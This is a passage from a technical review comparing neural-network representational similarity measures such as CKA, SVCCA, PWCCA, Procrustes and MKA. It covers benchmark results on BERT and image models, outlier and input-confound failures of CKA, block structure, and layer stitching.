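The rank correlation is 1 if the distances put the representations in the same order as the differences in behaviour, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For example, suppose three layers fall short of the reference by 2, 6 and 15 percentage points. A measure that gives them distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 has a correlation of 1. If the first two distances were swapped, the correlation would be 0.5.

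The main results for language models, using Spearman's rank correlation, are:

| What varies | Behaviour | Linear CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 0.876 | 0.763 | 0.862 |
| Seed and layer depth | Probe: positive or negative review? (SST-2) | 0.905 | 0.829 | 0.890 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe: positive or negative review? (SST-2) | 0.751 | 0.870 | 0.860 |
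| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.462 | 0.568 | 0.551 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on questions about opposites | 0.227 | 0.204 | 0.243 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on questions about numbers | 0.122 | 0.031 | 0.071 |

CKA performs best when the layers vary in depth, which is the condition closest to the matching test. Probe accuracy in BERT depends strongly on depth and only weakly on seed, so a measure that is more sensitive to depth than to seed does well. When the representations vary in how many components have been removed, PWCCA and Procrustes perform better than CKA.

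In the first four rows, Procrustes is never more than 0.02 behind the leading measure, while CKA is up to 0.12 behind and PWCCA up to 0.11. But the overall averages for language are close (0.580 for Procrustes, 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA), so the case for Procrustes depends more on its consistency across tests than on a large lead in any of them.

For images, the benchmark compared the layers of five small residual networks. CKA and Procrustes score almost the same, with Spearman correlations of 0.507 and 0.485 respectively for one probe and 0.372 and 0.363 for another. Procrustes is slightly ahead for both probes under Kendall's rank correlation. Ding and colleagues could not compute PWCCA for these networks, because the layers had more features than there were images.

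Plain CCA is the closest measure to SVCCA in the benchmark. In the appendix, Ding and colleagues report scores of 0.849 and 0.857 for its mean correlation on the two depth tests, higher than PWCCA's. However, they list p-values of 1 beside these scores, which do not fit such strong positive correlations, so the signs may be wrong. For deleted components, plain CCA averages 0.75, about the same as CKA.

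### When the seed does matter

The HANS result challenges the idea that a good measure should ignore seeds. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The benchmark used 100 copies of BERT that started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the seed for fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). The copies performed similarly on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on the part of HANS used in the benchmark ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

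Ding and colleagues recorded these models' activations on ordinary sentences, yet the distances between the activations correlated with the differences in the models' accuracy on HANS. Some differences between seeds therefore matter for behaviour. A measure that ignored all differences between seeds would be ideal for matching layers, but it would give all 100 models the same score and could not predict which of them would fail on HANS.

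CKA's disadvantage comes mainly from the upper layers. In layers 6 and 7, its correlation with HANS accuracy is slightly higher than that of PWCCA or Procrustes. In the last layer it drops to 0.192, compared with 0.574 for PWCCA and 0.465 for Procrustes. When Ding and colleagues resampled the models to estimate the uncertainty, CKA's correlation was clearly lower than the other two in layers 8 to 12, but the differences in layers 1 to 7 could have been due to chance.

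No measure did well on the last two rows of the table, which come from 100 smaller BERT models covering every combination of ten pretraining and ten fine-tuning seeds. Correlations were also low for image classifiers, averaging 0.060 for Procrustes and 0.057 for CKA across 19 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and noise. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy on these tests may vary too little, or that differences from pretraining and fine-tuning may be hard to account for together. Whatever the reason, a similarity score computed on ordinary data is a poor substitute for running the models on the difficult data.

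The benchmark is also limited because it reduces behaviour to a single number. Two layers can give the same probe accuracy but contain different information, and a measure that correctly detected the difference would score lower for it. Ding and colleagues therefore look for a measure that does well across many kinds of behaviour, and do not expect a correlation near 1 on any single test.

### SVCCA and CKA in the ReSi benchmark

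ReSi compares SVCCA with CKA directly. Klabunde and colleagues tested 24 measures on 14 architectures, which process text, images or graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Six tests cover both behaviour and layer order:

| Test | What a good measure should do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Give lower similarity to models whose accuracies differ more |
| Output difference | Give lower similarity to models whose predictions differ more |
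| Random labels | Separate models that trained on correct labels from those that memorised random ones |
| Shortcuts | Separate models that rely on an artificial clue to the answer from those that do not |
| Augmentation | Separate models that trained with different amounts of altered data |
| Layer order | Give lower similarity to layers that are further apart in the same network |

The layer-order test considers nested pairs of layers. Layers 4 and 5 should be at least as similar as layers 3 and 6, because the outer pair encloses the inner one. In general, a measure *s* should satisfy

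$$s(X_i, X_l) \le s(X_j, X_k) \quad\text{whenever}\quad i \le j < k \le l.$$

On this test, CKA beats SVCCA for all seven vision architectures on both image datasets. CKA satisfies the rule in 92% of cases on average, compared with 71% for SVCCA. This is consistent with CKA's success at matching layers in convolutional networks. However, the test is applied to one network at a time, so it does not show whether a measure is unaffected by a change of seed.

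The other five tests use only the last hidden layer. Klabunde and colleagues give detailed results for BERT on film reviews and for ResNet-18 on photographs. In the table, the accuracy, output and layer-order rows are rank correlations. The middle three rows show how well the scores distinguish pairs of models in the same group from other pairs. A perfect result is 1, and random scores would average about 0.29, or 0.44 for BERT's augmentation test, which has fewer groups.

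| Test | BERT: SVCCA | BERT: CKA | BERT: PWCCA | ResNet-18: SVCCA | ResNet-18: CKA | ResNet-18: PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.08 | −0.06 | −0.33 | 0.29 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| Output difference | 0.47 | 0.48 | −0.32 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Random labels | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Shortcuts | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
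| Layer order | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.11 |

Ordering layers well is neither necessary nor sufficient for tracking behaviour in the last layer. In BERT, CKA orders the layers much better than SVCCA does, but the two score almost the same on every other test. PWCCA orders BERT's layers perfectly, yet it tends to rate models as more similar when their outputs differ more. In ResNet-18, by contrast, PWCCA barely detects the order of the layers but separates models by shortcuts and augmentation about as well as CKA does.

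These results are for two models. The overall rankings favour CKA more clearly, placing it first of the 24 measures for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Klabunde and colleagues point out that SVCCA, though prominent, does not stand out in general. They recommend CKA or distance correlation (a related measure based on distances between inputs) for language models. For vision they recommend the overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours, which few researchers had used for this purpose.

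ReSi also shows that rescaling the layers before computing the Procrustes distance can improve how well it orders them. On one of the image datasets, the rescaled version orders layers at least as well as the unscaled version in all seven architectures. For one vision Transformer, rescaling raises the share of correctly ordered pairs from 70% to 100%. The results on the other dataset are mixed. These findings give some support to the suspicion that a difference in scale partly caused the Procrustes distance's poor result in Balogh and Jelasity's matching test.

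Klabunde and colleagues checked that their groups of models behaved differently, and left out groups that did not. They acknowledge that two models can behave identically and still work differently inside. A measure that detected such a difference would score worse on these tests, even though it was right about the difference.

### Telling model families apart

Another way to compare measures is to check whether they give higher scores to pairs of models of the same kind. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, grouped 35 image models into families by architecture and by whether their training used labels. All the models trained on the same photographs, so differences in training data could not explain the result.

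For each measure, the study calculated how far apart the scores within families and between families lie, relative to their spread:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{within}} - \mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}}.$$

If models in the same family score 0.8 on average, models in different families score 0.5, and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, then *d*′ is 3. The results on ImageNet photographs were:

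| Measure | *d*′ |
|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis (correlates distances between inputs) | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching (pairs individual neurons) | 3.59 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 1.02 |

CKA separates the model families far better than SVCCA, which comes last. Wu and colleagues note that measures allowing more flexible transformations between layers do worse. They suggest that models from different families may contain similar information that a linear readout can extract, but arrange it differently. This arrangement affects CKA scores, but much of it has no effect on CCA scores. They leave open whether this explains the low scores of the CCA-based measures or whether those measures are simply poor.

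However, a measure can separate families without tracking behaviour. Two families could arrange images differently and still give the same answers. A high *d*′ would then show only that the measure detects how researchers built and trained the models. CKA is therefore a good choice for identifying a model's family, but this does not resolve the problem that Ding and colleagues found with deleted components.

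Wu and colleagues also combined the scores of several measures into one, which raised *d*′ to 12.42. Their method repeatedly blends each model's similarities with those of its nearest neighbours. This blending tends to tighten clusters by itself, so the combined score's *d*′ is not directly comparable with those of single measures.

### Testing behaviour by stitching

Stitching, which Balogh and Jelasity also used to match layers, makes behaviour part of the comparison itself. If a simple map *T* joins layer *l* of network A to the part of network B after layer *m*, the combined network's output for an input *x* is

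$$\hat{y} = B_{>m}\bigl(T(A_{\le l}(x))\bigr).$$

Training changes only the map. If the combined network is nearly as accurate as B, then layer *l* of A contains the information that the rest of B needs, in a form that a simple map can convert.

Stitching can reveal similarities and differences that both measures miss. In Yamins and Nayebi's example with a hundred copies of a feature, CKA and SVCCA are both close to 0, but stitching would lose nothing, because each layer is an exact linear function of the other. When two layers share only their large component, both scores can be close to 1, but the stitched network could fail if B depends on the small component that they do not share.

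The weakness of this method is that, if A's layer already separates the classes well, a map trained for accuracy can turn that information into any pattern that makes B give the right answer. This may explain the unusual activations and failed self-matches that Balogh and Jelasity found. High accuracy after stitching therefore shows that A's layer has enough information for the task, but not that the two layers represent it in the same way.

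Fitting the map to B's activations avoids training it on the task. Even then, Balogh and Jelasity matched fewer blocks correctly when they scored the fit by the stitched network's accuracy, a behavioural measure, than by the remaining error. This is probably because several blocks of A can give B enough information to classify the images correctly.

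## When does CKA give a misleading score?

Linear CKA can fall almost to zero when the representation of one input out of ten thousand moves, and it can come close to 1 for two networks with random weights. Using more inputs corrects the bias from having too few, but it fixes neither of these problems. CKA also fails to detect deleted components, which is a separate problem.

### One distant input

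Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, work out what happens to linear CKA when some of a layer's inputs move and the rest stay put. The simplest case has a single moving input. Let *X* be a layer's centred table, and let *Y* be a copy in which input *k* has moved a distance *c* in the direction of a unit vector *v*. After centring again,

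$$Y = X + c\,a v^{\top},$$

where *a* has the entry 1 − 1/*n* for input *k* and −1/*n* for every other input. The copy's table of dot products is

$$YY^{\top} = XX^{\top} + c\left(Xv\,a^{\top} + a\,(Xv)^{\top}\right) + c^2\,aa^{\top}.$$

As *c* grows, the last term swamps the others, so CKA ends up comparing $XX^{\top}$ with $aa^{\top}$, a table that records only that input *k* is far from the rest. Since $X^{\top}a$ is the original position $x_k$, the score tends to

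$$\frac{a^{\top}XX^{\top}a}{\lVert XX^{\top}\rVert_F\,\lVert a\rVert^2} = \frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert x_k\rVert^2}{\text{mean of }\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{d},$$

where *d* is the layer's effective dimension. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 20 and an input that started at a typical distance from the centre, the limit is about 0.0004, even though 9,999 inputs have not moved relative to one another.

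The four-input layer from the start shows the decline. Input c begins at (1, −1) and moves outwards along the falling diagonal:

| Position of input c | Linear CKA with the original | SVCCA with the original |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| (4, −4) | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| (10, −10) | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| (100, −100) | 0.08 | 0.82 |

SVCCA's score drops less because the move affects only one direction. For any weights *w* perpendicular to *v*, *Yw* equals *Xw* no matter how large *c* is. A layer with *p* independent directions therefore keeps at least *p* − 1 canonical correlations of exactly 1, so the untruncated CCA score is at least (*p* − 1)/*p*.

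Truncation weakens this protection. Once the outlier accounts for more than 99% of the variance, SVCCA keeps only the outlier's direction, and its score against a 50-direction layer with 10,000 inputs would typically be about 0.07. But the outlier has to be about 1,000 times as far from the centre as a typical input before this happens, whereas CKA in the example above loses half its value at about 60 times the typical distance, if the input moves in a direction where the layer does not otherwise vary. This comparison follows from the formulas, and Davari and colleagues did not test SVCCA.

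### Shifting a whole group

The same calculation covers a group of inputs that moves together. If a proportion ρ of the inputs stays put and their average position is $\bar{x}_S$, Davari and colleagues prove that linear CKA tends to

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\text{mean of }\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{d}.$$

The formula does not include the direction of the move. In a test on 20,000 artificial points in 1,000 dimensions, half in one cube and half in a neighbouring cube, they moved the second cube away in a random direction. CKA soon fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.11. RBF CKA also fell at bandwidths of 1 and 0.5 times the median distance, but not at 0.2, where only close neighbours count. Using that bandwidth avoids the drop, but it did worst of the three that Kornblith and colleagues tried for matching layers in convolutional networks.

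A more realistic test used the last layer before the output of a small network trained on CIFAR-10. Moving the representations of one class of images, without crossing the boundaries between classes, reduced CKA with the original layer to about zero, although a single linear classifier was more than 90% accurate on both versions. Moving the representation of one image had the same effect, but only at a much larger distance.

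Whether these low scores are errors depends on what the researcher wants to know. Moving a class changes its distances from the other images, and Kornblith and colleagues argued that such distances matter. But the move has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are perpendicular to *v*, so a drop in CKA does not show that the network behaves differently.

SVCCA did not show this fault in the one direct test. In *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) separated two uniform clouds of points by increasing distances. CKA declined, while SVCCA gave the maximum score in every condition. This agrees with the argument about canonical correlations, since shifting a group also changes only one direction. But it is weak evidence that SVCCA is the better measure, because a measure that gave the same score for any input would also have passed.

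### Heat maps made to order

Davari and colleagues also changed CKA scores by training. They took a network that was already accurate on CIFAR-10 and trained it further to keep its outputs while its heat map approached a chosen target. The quantity to minimise was

$$L_{\text{distill}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \ln\cosh\left(M_{ij} - M^{\text{target}}_{ij}\right),$$

where $L_{\text{distill}}$ measures how far the outputs have drifted from the original network's, and $M_{ij}$ is the CKA between layers *i* and *j*. They lowered λ whenever accuracy on held-out images fell too far, and raised it otherwise.

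| Target | Accuracy, linear CKA (%) | Accuracy, RBF CKA with bandwidth 0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| All layers as different as possible | 85.4 | 84.3 |

The networks modified with linear CKA also did about as well as the original on distorted images, averaging 65.5% to 66.0%, compared with 66.0% for the original. Davari and colleagues also used drawings of a Christmas tree and a goblin as targets, and the heat maps came to resemble them with little loss of accuracy. When they plotted the last hidden layer of a modified network, part of one class had moved far away from everything else. This is the shift that their theorem describes, although they had not specified how the optimiser should change the scores.

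The experiment does not show that ordinary training produces such heat maps. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never meet these transformations, and they warn most strongly about models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as downloaded ones. The modified layers also differ from the originals, so a different CKA score is correct. But the experiment does show that a network's behaviour cannot be inferred from its heat map. None of the papers covered here tries the same attack on SVCCA. A single shift would barely change the SVCCA score, so an optimiser would have to change it some other way.

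Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity its measure captures. A quick additional check is to recompute CKA without the few inputs that have the largest activations. If the score changes a great deal, those inputs mostly determined the original score.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

CKA can also give a high score to networks with little in common, mainly in early layers. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one that had memorised random labels and an untrained one. CKA was fairly high in the first layers, even though the filters looked drastically different and their features were not equally useful to a linear classifier.

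*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* attributes misleading CKA scores to similarities between the inputs. Images with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in the first few layers of any network, so each early layer's table of similarities between images partly matches the table for the raw images. Two networks can therefore have a high CKA because both their tables resemble that one. In the paper's example, two random networks were created by adding a large amount of noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. Their first layers had a CKA of 0.99. The first layers of the trained network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, though they should have had far more in common. These figures come from only 20 images, so the bias from few inputs may have contributed.

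The correction removes the part of each layer's table that the inputs can explain:

1. Compute the table of similarities between the raw inputs, $K^0$, with the same kernel as for the layers.
2. For each layer's table *K*, find the multiple of $K^0$ that fits it best by least squares:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (K^0_{ij})^2}.$$

3. Subtract that multiple, leaving the residual $K - \hat{\alpha}K^0$.
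4. Set any negative eigenvalues of the residual to zero and rescale what remains, because CKA needs a valid kernel and the subtraction may not leave one.
5. Compute CKA between the two corrected tables.

The centred tables can again be treated as long vectors. Suppose each layer's table is the sum of the input table, with length 3, and a part of its own, with length 1. Suppose also that the input table and the two layers' own parts are all perpendicular to one another. Ordinary CKA is then 9/10 = 0.9, although the layers share only the inputs. The correction subtracts the whole input table from both, which reduces the score to 0 (ignoring the fourth step, which could change it slightly). In the 20-image illustration, the corrected scores were 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, so the trained pair scored higher, as expected.

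A larger test compared a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with 50 others trained on CIFAR-10. A pair counted as detected in a given block of layers if its score was significantly higher than the scores between random networks. The paper made the random networks either by adding noise to the ImageNet model's weights or by shuffling them:

| Block | CKA, noise (%) | CKA, shuffled (%) | Corrected CKA, noise (%) | Corrected CKA, shuffled (%) |
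|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 28 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the last three blocks, neither version detected more than 2% of the pairs. The paper suggests that networks trained on different classes may differ too much there. It also acknowledges that subtracting a multiple of the input table may not be enough in deep layers, where the inputs could affect the similarities in a more complicated way. Subtracting the previous layer's table instead helped in deep blocks, but it discards the earlier layers' contribution.

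Corrected CKA also tracked differences between tasks much better than ordinary CKA in one test. The paper fine-tuned a language model on four languages and tested whether the change in its layers reflected how far each language was from English. The rank correlation was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with corrected CKA. For predicting which image classifiers would have similar accuracy on distorted images, the improvement was negligible, from 0.139 to 0.145.

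### Why the matching test misses this fault

Ordinary and corrected CKA both found the corresponding layer in the paper's averaged results for five ResNet-18 models, so the matching test does not reveal the inflated scores. If the inputs raise every candidate layer's score by a similar amount, the same layer still scores highest.

CKA does not seem to depend on the influence of the inputs to match layers, because the corrected version still matches layers after removing most of that influence. The influence could still help with matching. It probably fades with depth at about the same rate in two copies of a network, so the amount left in a layer is a clue to the layer's position.

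The paper does not test SVCCA or other CCA-based measures, but SVCCA probably has the same fault. If two early layers were both invertible linear functions of the pixels, CCA would give them a score of 1, whereas CKA could give a lower one. The correction cannot be applied directly to SVCCA, which has no table of similarities from which to subtract the similarity of the inputs. A researcher would instead have to remove the part of the activations that can be linearly predicted from the pixels.

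### A few images that dominate a layer

Outliers also arise in ordinary training. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, used CKA to compare all the layers within each of many residual networks of different widths and depths. In the largest networks, many consecutive layers had nearly identical representations, which appeared as a bright square on the heat map. Nguyen et al. call this pattern the block structure. Whether it appears depends on a network's size relative to its training set, since narrower networks also developed it when they had less data.

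In these layers, the first principal component accounts for most of the variance. As its share approaches 100%, linear CKA reduces to the overlap between the two layers' first components,

$$\operatorname{CKA}_{\text{linear}} \approx \langle u_X^1, u_Y^1\rangle^2,$$

and the network passes this component on from layer to layer. When Nguyen and colleagues removed it from every layer, the block almost disappeared. Removing it from networks without a block changed little. Across seeds, however, the layers inside the block were highly dissimilar, while layers outside it still showed some similarity.

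Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the first component to a small group of images. Most images lie close to zero along it, but these lie orders of magnitude further out. In two copies of a 164-layer network trained from different seeds, the images in this group all had blue backgrounds in one copy and white backgrounds in the other. Plain blue images activated the first copy even more strongly, but plain white ones did not. The blocks do not match across seeds because each seed has different dominant images.

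Removing the 10% most dominant images eliminated the block in all three copies that Nguyen and colleagues examined, and in one copy removing 1% was enough. Debiasing does not eliminate the block, which appeared even though both papers used a debiased estimator. Changing the kernel helps only partly. The linear kernel gave the strongest blocks, but the dominant images also affected results with cosine and RBF kernels, and whenever a block appeared, removing those images eliminated it.

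An invented example shows how a dominant component misleads CKA in both directions. Each layer has one component with a variance of 90 and five with a variance of 2, and the components that two layers do not share are uncorrelated:

| What the two layers share | Linear CKA | SVCCA, 99% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dominant component, as within a block | 0.998 | 0.17 |
| Everything except the dominant component, as across seeds | 0.002 | 0.83 |

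SVCCA should be less affected here because it keeps all six components, though it would fail like CKA if the dominant component accounted for more than 99% of the variance. Neither paper tested SVCCA on block structure, so this is a prediction.

The high CKA scores within the block seem to partly reflect real redundancy between its layers. Linear classifiers trained on successive layers of the block hardly improved, and Nguyen and colleagues could delete parts of the middle of the network with little loss of accuracy. But matching layers across seeds would still be difficult, because the candidates inside a block are almost interchangeable and none of them resembles the layer being matched. Excluding every image that dominates either network should help, though no study described here has measured how much this would raise matching accuracy.

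Nguyen and colleagues also prevented the block during training by adding a penalty whenever a layer's first component exceeded 20% of its variance. Corresponding layers became more similar across seeds, and accuracy did not fall. For one deep network on CIFAR-100, it rose from 74.1% to 75.1%. Randomly altering the colours of the training images also weakened the block, as expected if background colour was the cause.

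### A replacement based on neighbours

Islam and colleagues propose changing the measure instead, so that distant inputs have less influence. Their manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA) still compares two tables of similarities, but it fills them in differently. Input *i* gets a non-zero similarity only to its *k* nearest neighbours, and that similarity falls with distance:

$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\operatorname{dist}(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right).$$

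Here $\rho_i$ is the distance from input *i* to its closest neighbour. The scale $\sigma_i$ is set separately for each input so that every row of the table adds up to the same total, which stops distant inputs from dominating. MKA then subtracts each row's mean and normalises as CKA does. A group of inputs that moves away as a unit keeps the same neighbours, so its rows stay the same.

In the test with two separated clouds, MKA settled at a high, constant score as the distance grew. A second test started with points on five rings and merged the rings one at a time, to see whether each measure's score changed steadily as the rings merged. MKA's score did so for every number of neighbours tried. SVCCA failed the test, while CKA failed with a bandwidth equal to the median distance but succeeded with a narrower one. SVCCA's steady scores for the separated clouds therefore do not mean that it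 follows the shape of the data well.

On real networks, the evidence for MKA is more mixed. Islam and colleagues tested it on the ReSi benchmark, where it had the best average rank for vision models, but ordinary CKA did clearly better for language models. On graphs, MKA performed as well as other measures that emphasise close neighbours. A simpler variant, which applies CKA's usual Gaussian kernel to nearest neighbours only, matched or beat MKA in many cases. Most of the benefit may therefore come from ignoring distant pairs rather than from MKA's particular weights.

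In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the block structure was visible under CKA, fainter under the simpler variant and absent from the later layers under MKA. This fits the explanation based on dominant images, but the absence of a block doesn't show that MKA can tell the layers apart correctly. Islam and colleagues also compared ResNet-18 networks with different random initialisations, but did not report how often MKA picked the corresponding layer.
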